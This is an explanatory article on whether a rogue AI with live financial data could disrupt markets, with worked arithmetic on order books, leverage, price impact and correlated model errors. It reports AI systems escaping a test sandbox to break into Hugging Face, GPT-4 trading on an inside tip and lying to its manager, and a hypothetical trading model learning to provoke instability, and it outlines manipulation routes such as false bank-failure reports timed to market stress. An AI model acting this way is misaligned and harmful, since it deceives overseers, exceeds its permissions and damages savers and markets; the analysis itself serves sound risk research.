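# Rogue AI with live data access and the disruption of global financial markets

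## The scenario and the market background it needs

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that an AI system acting against its operators' intentions, with live access to sensitive financial data, could cause panic and disorder in the world's markets. The argument draws on research into how, in a financial crisis, a loss at one institution brings down others that looked sound the day before, and on AI safety research into how a system built for one purpose can end up pursuing another. The Straits Times' *The next financial crisis could start with an algorithm* (2026) reports that banks, asset managers and payment companies already rely on AI for credit assessment, fraud detection and investment decisions, which makes the risk a practical question.

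A rogue AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend and would stop if they could. News reports use the word more loosely. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, says an AI agent (a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text) "goes rogue" whenever it acts beyond its assigned task, which would include harmless actions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, reserves "potentially rogue" for autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. A system that disrupted a stock exchange for an afternoon would meet the news definition but fall well short of Bengio's.

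Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. An AI system has, or acquires, an aim its operators did not intend.
2. It has live data access: it receives prices, orders, payments or news as they arise, some of them not public.
3. It can act on that data, by trading, paying, publishing or breaking into other systems.
4. Its act moves prices, or shakes confidence in a market or an institution.
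5. The movement spreads to other traders, firms and markets.
6. The safeguards fail to stop it, both the firm's own and those of exchanges and central banks.

All six steps must happen for a catastrophe. If the movement does not spread, one firm has had a costly accident. If it spreads but an exchange halts trading in time, prices may recover by the close. Long chains like this tend to sound more likely than they are. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about one time in 64. Nobody has measured the real odds of each step, and they would probably rise together, because an AI capable of breaking into a payment system at step 3 is also better placed to get round the safeguards at step 6.

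Step 1 does not require malice. Bengio argues that an AI that has to work out how to reach a goal will form its own subgoals, which people may not have wanted. He compares this to how society asks companies to maximise profit within the law, and some find loopholes that let them obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. A trading system told only to make money is in a similar position.

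Steps 3 and 6 closely parallel the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a 2023 survey of expert opinion that deals with the far larger danger of an existential catastrophe. To pose that danger, an AI would have to be given or gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance, then manipulate them while defeating countermeasures. Many experts thought this very unlikely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and says they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Causing a market panic would take less than these sources describe, and might require only one of those abilities for a few minutes.

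### What an AI can see and what it can do

What the AI could do depends largely on whether it has read access, which lets it see data, or write access, which lets it change something, for example by placing an order, sending a payment or publishing a statement. Any particular agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) about the change from chatbots to agents therefore overstates the case when it claims that "Anything someone could do on a computer, an AI agent could do." The claim is still a fair warning about what can happen when an operator sets those permissions carelessly.

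An AI can gain access with an operator's permission or take it without permission. A bank that connects an AI to its client files to draft reports has granted read access. A fund that lets an agent place orders up to a daily limit has granted write access. As an example of an AI taking access, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026), in a set of lecture slides titled *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran in July 2026 without its usual filters on risky cyber activity. Two models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Danielsson attributes the autonomy to the deployed system (the model with its tools, data and permissions) rather than to the model alone. Hugging Face is not a bank, and the case is not evidence about steps 4 to 6, but it does show that an AI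 can reach systems its operator never gave it permission to use.

Read access can turn into write access without hacking. An agent that reads a mailbox may find a password in it. An agent that only writes advice for human traders can still move money if they follow it. Bengio expects systems with a command of language to become good at influencing people.

Sensitive data is information that is not public and could move prices or harm its owners if someone used or released it. In finance it includes:

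- company results before publication, such as a draft report showing that a bank has made a loss;
- deals under negotiation, such as the price one company plans to offer for another;
- client orders, such as a pension fund's instruction to sell $2 billion of bonds over the coming week;
- positions and borrowing, such as the share price at which a particular hedge fund would have to start selling;
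- payment and deposit flows, such as hour-by-hour withdrawals from a bank;
- official decisions, such as an interest-rate change that a central bank will announce tomorrow;
- customer records, such as names with account numbers;
- credentials, such as the digital key that authorises a bank's payments.

Unpublished results and takeover prices are standard examples of inside information, which is non-public information likely to move a price. The law forbids trading on it. Credentials matter because whoever holds them has write access. Most of the other information loses its value quickly. For example, knowing about a bank's loss is worth little to a trader once the bank has announced it. The scenario therefore specifies live access and not just a large archive.

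### How a price forms and how a fall feeds itself

According to step 4, one participant's act can move a price. That depends on the order book, which is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell a given share. Here is a very small order book.

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 200 | $10.01 | 200 |
| $9.98 | 300 | $10.02 | 300 |
| $9.90 | 500 | $10.10 | 500 |
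| $9.00 | 500 | $11.00 | 500 |

No trade takes place while the best buyer offers $9.99 and the best seller asks $10.01. Then someone sends an order to sell 600 shares immediately at whatever price is available. The exchange matches it with the highest offers to buy first: 200 shares at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and the last 100 at $9.90. The seller receives an average of $9.97 a share, but the latest price displayed to everyone is $9.90, which is 1 per cent below the original midpoint of $10.00.

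Many of the orders in a real book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker had placed the orders in the top two rows, and cancelled them just before the sale because it suspected that the seller knew something. The same 600 shares would then go to the remaining buyers, 500 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.00, and the price would fall by 10 per cent. The price would fall further than before because the market had lost liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. So an AI could do more damage by frightening market makers away than by selling heavily itself.

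In step 5, borrowing makes the fall larger. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million, bought with $20 million of its own capital and $80 million of borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, is 5, the most its lender allows. A 10 per cent fall cuts the shares to $90 million. The loan is still $80 million, so the fund's capital halves to $10 million and its leverage rises to 9. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. The fund can meet it by paying down the loan with $8 million of new cash, or by selling $40 million of shares to repay debt. If it sells, the price drops again, and other funds may get margin calls that force them to sell too. Economists call this loop a fire sale.

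Clearing houses exist partly to keep one firm's failure from spreading in this way. A clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so if one side of a trade goes bankrupt, the other still gets what it is owed. To protect itself, it collects margin from its members and asks for more as prices move. This works well for isolated failures, but when prices swing sharply, many firms must find cash within hours, including firms that made no mistake, and some will sell assets to get it.

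### Disruption and crisis

A market disruption is a period of disorderly prices or halted trading that may leave no lasting damage. One example is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. A financial crisis is a breakdown in lending, payments or funding that harms the wider economy, as in 2008, when banks stopped lending to one another and people who worked outside finance lost their jobs.

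Evidence that an algorithm can disrupt markets is only weak evidence that it can cause a financial crisis, though people who write about AI and markets often move from one claim to the other. The Straits Times lists the familiar channels through which crises have spread: excessive leverage, fragile balance sheets, shortages of liquidity and sudden shifts in sentiment. An AI might cause the shift in sentiment in an afternoon, but heavy borrowing and weak balance sheets take years to build up, and without them a fall in prices mostly makes some investors poorer. The remedies also differ. A circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit, can end a disruption but does nothing for a bank that cannot repay its depositors.

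### Four routes from an AI to disorder

An AI with write access to a trading account could place orders large or misleading enough to move a price, and other traders' reactions could then move it further. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

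A second route is to spread false or leaked information, which doesn't require a trading account. An AI could publish a fabricated report that a bank is failing, or leak a true one that the bank had kept confidential. Depositors would then withdraw their money and investors would sell.

An AI could also attack the systems that finance depends on, such as payment networks, exchanges or ownership records. The harm would come from people being unable to pay or trade, and from people doubting whether the records are right.

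Finally, AI agents that learned from similar data and respond to the same signals may all sell at once, making a bad day in the markets worse. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described this danger in a June 2026 speech, reported in the Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*.

This kind of herding can happen without a rogue AI. Every system involved can be doing what its owner wants, so the argument doesn't need step 1, and controls designed to detect a misbehaving system will find nothing. People can also use the other three routes deliberately, with an obedient AI as the tool. According to an article from the business school IMD, users may create market stress on purpose because it is very profitable for anyone who knows it is coming. The damage might look the same from outside as damage caused by a rogue AI, but the remedy for misuse is to stop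 the person using the system.

### Who has put the scenario forward

*AI Goes Rogue*, an early short version of the scenario, was a Halloween piece about a popular fear, published in October 2019 in The Batch, the newsletter of the teaching company deeplearning.ai. In it, an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could "crash markets" if it had access to the systems that run finance, security and communications. The piece takes that access for granted and gives no mechanism for the crash. It also dismisses the worry as speculation and tells readers they have plenty of time to prepare, advice that came three years before ChatGPT and has aged badly. The newsletter was still sceptical in 2023, when it published a letter arguing that sensational claims about human extinction would themselves do serious harm. That objection has less force against claims about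 a market panic, since such panics have happened many times without AI.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known version of this idea in 2023. Steyn's *Is AI on a path to economic catastrophe* (2023) reports his warning that AI could cause a financial disaster of unprecedented scale, and compares it with the crisis of 2007-08, when few people understood the products that banks were selling each other. Harari repeated the warning to central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements in May 2024, where he described a financial system that nobody could understand or hold to account, according to The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024). He explained his reasoning later that year in an interview with Bruce Edwards for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He said that money rests on shared belief, and "when people stop believing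 in the story, everything collapses." He also said that humans have so far invented every financial device, but AIs may invent some that no human can understand, let alone regulate.

This is a serious argument about step 6, since a regulator cannot supervise a product it does not understand, but it has little to do with the rest of the chain. Harari's AI does not need live data, and in the interview he does not name any act that would set off the collapse. The AI does not have to be rogue either. A bank could ask it for a profitable new product and sell that product for years before anyone discovered what it did under stress.

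The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its version, *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), in February 2024. It discusses financial markets twice. Under "systemic risks", it cites the 2010 flash crash as a case of algorithms moving too fast for human oversight. Under "rogue AI", it describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model playing a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an inside tip and then lied about it to its simulated manager. Neither example shows a rogue AI damaging a market, because the crash involved no rogue system and the experiment harmed no market. Eisenpress doesn't explain how a single dishonest trader could make a market fall, so steps 4 and 5 are missing. In another article published by the institute, on AI in finance, the researcher Michael Wellman hopes to "redesign markets to make them safer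 for the AIs", though he doubts that anyone can manage the threat with complete reliability.

Press versions of the scenario multiplied in 2026, but most don't involve a rogue AI. Thomas (2026), in *Where will AI strike first?*, imagines trading systems that all learned from the same data, read one ambiguous headline and sell at once. Humans then join in, and trillions of dollars disappear by mid-morning. He gives no evidence that the systems are so alike and doesn't mention trading halts. He also thinks the first disaster is much more likely to be the collapse of the film and video-game industries. The Straits Times describes a crisis triggered by a faulty model whose errors spread from bank to bank and across borders. The Week's *AI* describes terrorists or dictators using AI to shut down financial markets. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, reports that Andreas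 Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, had advised people to keep a few weeks' spending in cash in case AI-powered attacks took out financial systems. The occasion was a cyberattack on refrigerators in French supermarkets, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee came closer to the full argument than any of these when it warned in April 2025 that autonomous trading systems might create crises because crises are profitable. The OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025) recorded the warning as a hazard because no such incident had yet occurred.

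## What one AI system could do with data and money

An AI trading on its own would have trouble trading enough to move a large market, because such markets absorb large orders every day and most sellers barely affect the price. Live data could partly make up for this by showing when buyers are scarce and which investors would have to sell if the price fell a little further.

### What live data is worth

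Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep*, explains how a trader could use such data. Hall sits on the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. His speech is a thought experiment about trading by neural networks, AI models that learn patterns from large amounts of data. He distinguishes value traders, who estimate what an asset is worth and buy when the price is lower, from flow-analysis traders, who try to work out who is about to buy or sell. If a bond is already cheap but a large fund has to keep selling it, the value trader buys, while the flow-analysis trader sells and pushes the price even further below what the bond is worth.

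Funds sometimes have to sell at bad prices because of their constraints. Hall mentions risk limits, narrow mandates and stop-losses, which are instructions to sell once a loss reaches a set size. Anyone who knows a fund's constraints can predict some of its sales. Fast trading algorithms already make similar predictions over very short periods. Some analyse the order book, and some send small orders to test how the market responds. Others start by selling to a big institution that is buying, then switch to buying alongside it when its orders keep coming.

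None of this requires secret information. Exchanges sell order-book data to anyone who pays, and Danielsson points out that market stress is easy to observe. It shows up in volatility, in the use of central bank lending facilities and in funding spreads, the extra interest that borrowers pay when lenders are nervous.

Sensitive data can identify individual firms and the size of their positions. Public data might show that hedge funds as a group have borrowed heavily to buy a certain share. A lender's own records might show that one fund must sell 5 million shares if the price drops below $9.50. An AI that could read those records would know how far to push the price and how much selling would follow.

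### How far one seller can push a price

Traders often estimate the effect of a large order with the square-root rule of price impact:

price move ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(quantity traded ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a constant, usually near 1. Bence Tóth and colleagues presented evidence for the rule in *Anomalous Price Impact and the Critical Nature of Liquidity in Financial Markets* (2011), using futures trades by the hedge fund Capital Fund Management. Because of the square root, a seller must sell four times as much to double the fall in price.

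If a large company's shares trade $1 billion a day with daily volatility of 1 per cent, selling $100 million of them, a tenth of a day's volume, lowers the price by 1% × √0.1, or about 0.3 per cent. If market stress raises volatility to 4 per cent and cuts volume to $250 million a day, the same sale is 40 per cent of a day's volume and lowers the price by 4% × √0.4, or about 2.5 per cent.

| | Calm market | Stressed market |
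|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 1% | 4% |
| Daily volume | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Fall caused by selling $100 million | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Sales needed for a 5% fall | $25 billion | $390 million |

The $25 billion figure is unreliable because it is 25 days' volume, and most of the orders behind the rule were no more than a few per cent of one day's. Even the sale of 40 per cent of a day's volume is much larger than most of those orders, so the estimate for that sale is uncertain too. The rule also describes an average over many orders, which traders had usually split up and sent gradually to avoid moving the price. An AI that wanted the price to fall could sell everything at once. In the very small order book described earlier, a sudden sale of 600 shares was enough to lower the price by 1 per cent. A sudden sale would probably push the price down further than the rule predicts, but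 the price would likely recover sooner if nothing was wrong with the company.

The stressed column is close to a worst case, because volume in big share markets usually rises in a panic. If volume had doubled to $2 billion while volatility rose to 4 per cent, the same sale would have lowered the price by only 0.9 per cent. High volatility and thin trading are more likely to occur together overnight, or in assets that few people trade.

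These figures are for one company, and a fall across the whole market would take far more. Investors often trade the market as a whole through index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Suppose $400 billion of one index future changes hands each day. Selling a tenth of that, $40 billion, would lower the index by about 0.3 per cent in calm conditions. Futures reduce the capital required, because a trader only has to deposit a fraction of the contracts' value, known as margin. If the margin is 5 per cent, the AI needs $2 billion to sell $40 billion of futures. To cause a 5 per cent fall in the stressed market, it would have to sell about $156 billion, with a deposit of nearly $8 billion. Clearing houses would probably be asking for larger deposits by then.

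The AI would also lose money if nobody else reacted. Under the rule, the price falls as the AI sells and rises as it buys back. On the $100 million sale in calm conditions, it would sell at about 0.2 per cent below the starting price on average and buy back at about 0.1 per cent below, losing roughly $100,000 before fees. To make a profit, it needs other people to sell after it does.

Forced sellers could provide that. Suppose leveraged funds own $1 billion of the company's shares and are all at a leverage limit of 5, like the fund in the earlier example. For every 1 per cent the price falls, they have to sell 4 per cent of their holdings to get back to the limit. In the stressed market, the AI's sale lowers the price by 2.5 per cent, so the funds must sell about $100 million, as much as the AI did. Their sales lower the price again and force further sales. If the rule still held for orders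 of this size, the total fall would be about 4.1 per cent, and the AI could buy its shares back for less than it sold them for. In the calm market, forced sales would only increase the total fall from 0.32 to 0.34 per cent.

A single AI is very unlikely to cause a market-wide fall in a calm market through trading alone. If the market were already weak, an AI with a few billion dollars of margin could make a bad day noticeably worse, especially if it knew who was close to being forced to sell.

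### An AI that learns to profit from turmoil

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about trading models that act with more autonomy than those then in use. Such a model might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in a way that sets off or amplifies price movements. It might also learn that periods of stress are profitable, and so "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events." The committee added that such models might collude or manipulate markets in other ways without their human manager intending or knowing it.

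Traders can profit from turmoil. A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains by buying them back after the price falls. Some options pay out after a large price move in either direction. But the committee offered no experiment or calculation to show that an AI would learn to cause turmoil, and the same report explains why such a model was still some way off. Trading firms that used neural networks ran them largely as rules-based systems with a person involved. Fully autonomous strategies would need much more high-quality data than many markets can supply. Data on how to profit from crises is especially scarce because crises are rare.

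It is also unclear how the AI would learn that it could cause a panic. A model that trains only on past prices cannot discover this, because the recorded prices do not respond to its orders. It would have to learn by trading enough real money to move the market, or by practising in a simulated market where other traders react. A language model might learn it from its training text, which includes accounts of people who made fortunes in past crises.

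Hall's speech, given a year before the committee's report, relies on the simulated market. He imagines a flow-analysis system called Flo, which trains alongside other AI traders by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, in this case profit. Flo learns to predict the other traders, then learns that sudden shifts in supply and demand raise its returns. At the extreme, it learns that instability offers the best returns, which gives it an incentive to amplify any outside shock.

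Hall calls this problem model misspecification, meaning that the system does what its makers asked, but the request was a mistake. A trading firm's owners want profit and usually also want the market to keep working, but Flo's reward includes only profit. Hall contrasts this with model failure, in which the system does not do what its makers asked. His example is an image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A trading model with the same flaw might switch from "buy" to "strong sell" after a tiny change in prices. That could be very expensive, but it would be an accident. Flo comes closer to a rogue AI because it would keep pursuing turmoil until somebody stopped it.

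Flo's tendency to amplify shocks could also stay hidden. Without a shock, Flo would trade much like any other system, so a firm that tested it only under ordinary conditions might find nothing wrong. This seems to be the most worrying part of Hall's account, because it doesn't require Flo to deceive anyone or even to have a plan.

The committee's claim is more ambitious than Hall's main example. An AI can amplify a shock just by adding to selling that has already begun, which is the cheap case in the table. Making a shock more likely means starting from calmer conditions, where it is very expensive to frighten people by trading. Amplification is therefore much more plausible, at least for an AI that can only trade.

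Hall said in 2024 that he was describing a possible future and had not seen such systems in the market. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The liquidity warning matters most for the arithmetic above, because a sale moves prices much more once market makers have withdrawn.

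### Why timing matters more than size

Market stress also makes cyberattacks more dangerous. Danielsson uses the term "double coincidence" for a shock, such as a cyberattack, that the financial system could manage on a calm day but that hits during a liquidity crisis, so that the shock and the crisis make each other worse. Firms contain most cyberattacks, and on an ordinary day an attack that stops a bank's payments is a costly operational problem. The same attack would have deepened a crisis on 1 October 2008, about two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, or on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash at the start of the Covid pandemic.

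A missed payment does more damage in a frightened market, partly because people who would tend to blame the bank's computers on a calm day take it as evidence that the bank has run out of money. Other banks then hold on to their cash, which leaves less for everyone else. The officials who would normally coordinate a response are already in emergency meetings, and the banks' crisis teams are busy looking for funding. An attack on the payment system itself would be worse still, because central banks use that system to get emergency money to the banks that need it.

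A random failure is unlikely to hit such a day. Danielsson suggests in the same slides that banks put profit first on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival first on the other. If that is a rough guide to how often the system is fragile, a failure at a random time has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling on a fragile day. An attacker can improve those odds by watching for signs of stress and waiting.

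An attacker might also create the market stress itself. Danielsson lists several ways to do this, such as selling into a thin market, spreading a false report that a bank is failing, or disabling a smaller institution. This first step would look like an ordinary market event, and the main attack would then hit a system that was already fragile. He warns that authorities may have absorbed a certain kind of attack many times and concluded that it is manageable, but the same attack could still surprise them in a crisis.

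Danielsson is writing about nation states, and the argument applies only partly to a rogue AI. Software can easily watch for market stress, and even a simple program can hold back an order until volatility passes a threshold. Waiting is harder, because the two dates in Danielsson's example are more than eleven years apart and a firm would almost certainly have replaced its AI models several times in between. Smaller episodes are more frequent, such as in autumn 2022, when the Bank of England had to step in to calm the market for UK government bonds. An AI that tried to cause the stress itself could avoid the wait, but it would need a method cheaper than trading, such as publishing a false report, which costs almost nothing.

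### Objections to the single-actor theory

Most trading systems control far too little money to do any of this, and brokers limit the size of the orders they accept. A bank or large fund might give an AI billions of dollars and the ability to borrow more, but borrowing would also magnify its losses. If the AI sold $40 billion of futures on $2 billion of margin and the market then rose by 5 per cent, it would lose the whole $2 billion. It would face margin calls well before that point, which would give its managers an urgent reason to check what it was doing. These limits would therefore stop nearly all AI systems, with a few possible exceptions inside the largest firms.

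An AI also has no legal accounts of its own, because brokers open accounts for people and companies and check who they are. An AI acting for itself would have to steal access, deceive a customer or find a human helper, and each of these gives somebody a chance to notice. This is a good reason to doubt that an escaped AI could quietly build up a fortune, but it doesn't apply to a system like Flo, which would trade through its firm's account with the firm's approval.

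Surveillance is a stronger safeguard, though it works better on people than on software. As Hall acknowledges, human traders can already profit from instability, and UK regulators address this with market abuse rules. Exchanges and brokers can trace a suspicious order to the firm that sent it. Much of the deterrent is fear of punishment, and Danielsson observes that an AI does not fear jail or losing a bonus. The people who run it do, and Hall stresses that trading managers remain responsible for what their algorithms do. They therefore have a strong reason to limit a system they do not fully understand.

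Harmful trades would be hard to detect in time. On a day when thousands of investors are selling, a sale intended to deepen the fall looks much like a sale by a fund that needs the cash. Investigators might be able to tell them apart weeks later. Firms also can't have a person approve every order. Breeden, of the Bank of England, called it unrealistic to rely on human involvement in every action an agent takes, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Hall suggests training systems like Flo to follow the regulators' rulebook, and says firms would have to test whether the system had learned to value compliance or only to avoid getting caught.

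Other traders may be the best defence. If an AI pushes down the shares of a sound company, value traders can make money by buying them, and their purchases stop the fall. Danielsson similarly argues that a financial institution's best response to a moderate shock is to absorb it and perhaps even trade against it. But when a shock threatens a firm's survival, the firm's best response may be to sell before everyone else does. A lone AI could then do serious damage with a fairly small push if enough other firms decided to sell at the same time.

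## How many similar AI systems could turn a shock into a crisis

A shock spreads when firms respond to it in ways that hurt other firms. A fund may sell because its lender insists, because it expects everyone else to sell, or because it relies on the same AI model as its competitors and the model has made a mistake. A rogue AI could cause the initial shock in any of these cases, and systems still under their owners' control could then cause the rest of the damage.

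### Forced sales

The fund in the earlier example had a leverage limit of 5. Suppose another fund has $100 million of assets, $10 million of capital and a limit of 10. A 2 per cent fall in the value of its assets costs it $2 million, which cuts its capital to $8 million and raises its leverage to 12.25. To get back to 10, it has to sell $18 million of assets.

The forced sale equals the loss multiplied by one less than the leverage limit, here $2 million × 9. Funds that borrow more therefore sell far more after the same fall in prices.

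| Leverage limit | Capital before | Capital after a 2% loss | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $48 million | $2 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $18 million | $8 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $8 million | $18 million |
| 20 | $5 million | $3 million | $38 million |

Whether the fall feeds on itself depends on how far these sales move the price. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, describes this with a loop gain, κ, which is the further fall that forced selling causes for each 1 per cent the price drops:

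total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

An initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 4 per cent if the loop gain is 0.5, and to 10 per cent if it is 0.8. At 1 or above, each round of selling lowers prices at least as much as the one before, and the formula has no finite answer. In practice the fall would end when value traders bought, the exchange halted trading or the funds had nothing left to sell.

The formula assumes that each extra sale moves the price as much as the last. Under the square-root rule, each extra sale moves it less than the one before, so cascades tend to die out. Kohli found this in a simulation of AI agents that manage savings for ordinary clients by trading 20 large US stocks. The clients had not borrowed, but many of the agents followed rules with a similar effect. Half cut their holdings when volatility rose, and 30 per cent had a rule to halve their holdings once a client had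 lost 15 per cent. When the agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading took at least 1.4 per cent off the index in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. When they managed 15 per cent, the figure was 2.2 per cent, and Kohli found no tipping point in that range.

Agents that checked their clients' risk every day and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as an automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

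Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents added about 8.6 percentage points to a fall of about 40 per cent in those 20 stocks. In the 2008 crash, they raised the lowest point slightly, because they had sold early and begun to buy back before the bottom. The main danger therefore seems to be in fast crashes. The simulation contains no banks, loans or payments, so it can show a market disruption getting worse but not causing a financial crisis.

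### Run or stay

Firms also sell by choice. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann write that a financial institution hit by a shock can either run, by selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding, or stay, by keeping its positions and perhaps buying. The right choice depends on whether a crisis follows, which depends largely on what other firms do.

| | Most other firms run | Most other firms stay |
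|---|---|---|
| **This firm runs** | Right: it sells before prices have fallen far | Wrong: it sells cheaply what it could have kept |
| **This firm stays** | Wrong: it sells last, at the worst prices, and may fail | Right: it keeps its assets and may profit by buying more |

Each firm therefore tries to guess what the majority will do and do it first. If enough firms expect a collapse and act on that expectation, they may cause one in a market that could have absorbed the shock.

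The failure of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 shows how much a bank can save by getting out early. People at its banks made the decisions over a few days. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank got out first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

Danielsson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, that AI systems across the industry would reach the same decision quickly. If they all stay in the market after a mild shock, prices stop falling before the trouble gets serious, so the systems might prevent several smaller crises. But a crisis that used to take days or weeks might take minutes or hours if they all pull out after a severe shock.

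Similar AI systems can turn a shock into a crisis without communicating with each other. When one withdraws from a market, prices move, and the others treat the movement as information and withdraw too. Systems that are still learning also learn from each other's trades, through a channel that nobody designed and supervisors may not be able to observe.

Central banks can stop a run by lending to firms that need cash, but officials need time to find out what is wrong and agree on what to do. A run can be more likely to start if firms expect the loans to come too late. Suppose running costs a firm $1 million whatever the others do, while staying costs nothing if they stay and $10 million if they run. The firm should run once it puts the chance of a general run above 10 per cent. If it expects a central bank loan in time to limit its loss to $4 million, that threshold rises to 25 per cent. If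 it expects the loan to arrive after the run is over, the threshold stays at 10 per cent. Danielsson also argues that official help works at human speed, so an AI that expects no timely help is more likely to run. One of his remedies is central bank lending that starts automatically.

This is a good explanation of why runs might get faster, but a weaker reason to expect more of them, because mild shocks are much more common than severe ones and the systems would calm the mild ones. Danielsson also assumes that the AI is good at working out what its owner should do, yet he warns that AI is least well informed about crises. A badly informed system might stay when it should run, which would hurt its owner but help the market. It might also run without good reason, and competitors using the same model might do the same.

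### Why shared errors do not average out

A model monoculture forms when many firms rely on the same few AI models and so make the same errors. Danielsson expects this to happen in finance because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models. He thinks models that anyone can download would do little to prevent it, since their makers train them on much the same data.

Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious error on a given day. On average, 10 will err each day. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the share that errs, a measure of how much it varies from day to day, is about 0.3 percentage points, and more than 20 agents will hardly ever err on the same day. But if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points, some 14 times as large.

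The calculation uses a formula that Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply to AI traders:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

N is the number of agents, ρ is the correlation between any two of them, and σ² is the variance for a single agent, here 0.01 × 0.99. The standard deviation is the square root of the result. Only the first term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows.

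| Number of agents | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15% | 5.26% |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 4.46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 4.45% |

A shared fault that appears on one day in a hundred could produce a correlation of 0.2. About 450 of the 1,000 agents err on that day, and only 5 or 6 err on each of the other 99. The average is still 10 a day, and a risk manager who watched both groups for a month would probably conclude that the correlated agents were safer.

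Ross and colleagues measured how alike real models are by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, because trading on that gap pushes the price toward the true value. The remaining trading was correlated between models. Its variance would still be about 0.010 after averaging over any number of such models, roughly half that of a single model.

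The correlation was higher between more capable models, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, a bank that switches to another company's best model gains little diversity. But the test covered only seven models, which make 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Some of the models were also very small, and they may have agreed less because their answers were more erratic.

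Agreement among models is also useful when they are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that the models moved the price towards its true value when their information was accurate and away from it when they all read the same false commentary.

### One flaw in many agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) develops the mathematics of shared models much further. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They consider a large group of agents that are built on the same model and might suffer a common shock, such as a faulty update.

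In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the shock occurs in 3 per cent of periods and causes 1 unit of harm per agent. Each agent also causes 0.15 units on average through its own errors, so the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. They measure severe outcomes by the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods. In a large group, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15, but the shock occurs in three of every five of those worst periods, which adds 0.6. The average harm in those periods is therefore 0.75 units per agent, more than four times the expected harm, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. Without the common shock, this average would approach 0.15.

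If the unintended aim is in a model that a thousand firms use, a thousand systems could act on it at once, each through an account that its owner has approved. This partly answers the objection that a single trading system controls too little money to matter. In Kohli's simulation, AI agents manage 5 per cent of the market. False pessimism in a provider that supplied 80 per cent of the agents lowered the index by about 1 per cent at its worst, compared with 0.2 per cent for one of ten equal providers. Concentration made the fall more than five times as large, but it was still no worse than on an ordinary bad day in the stock market.

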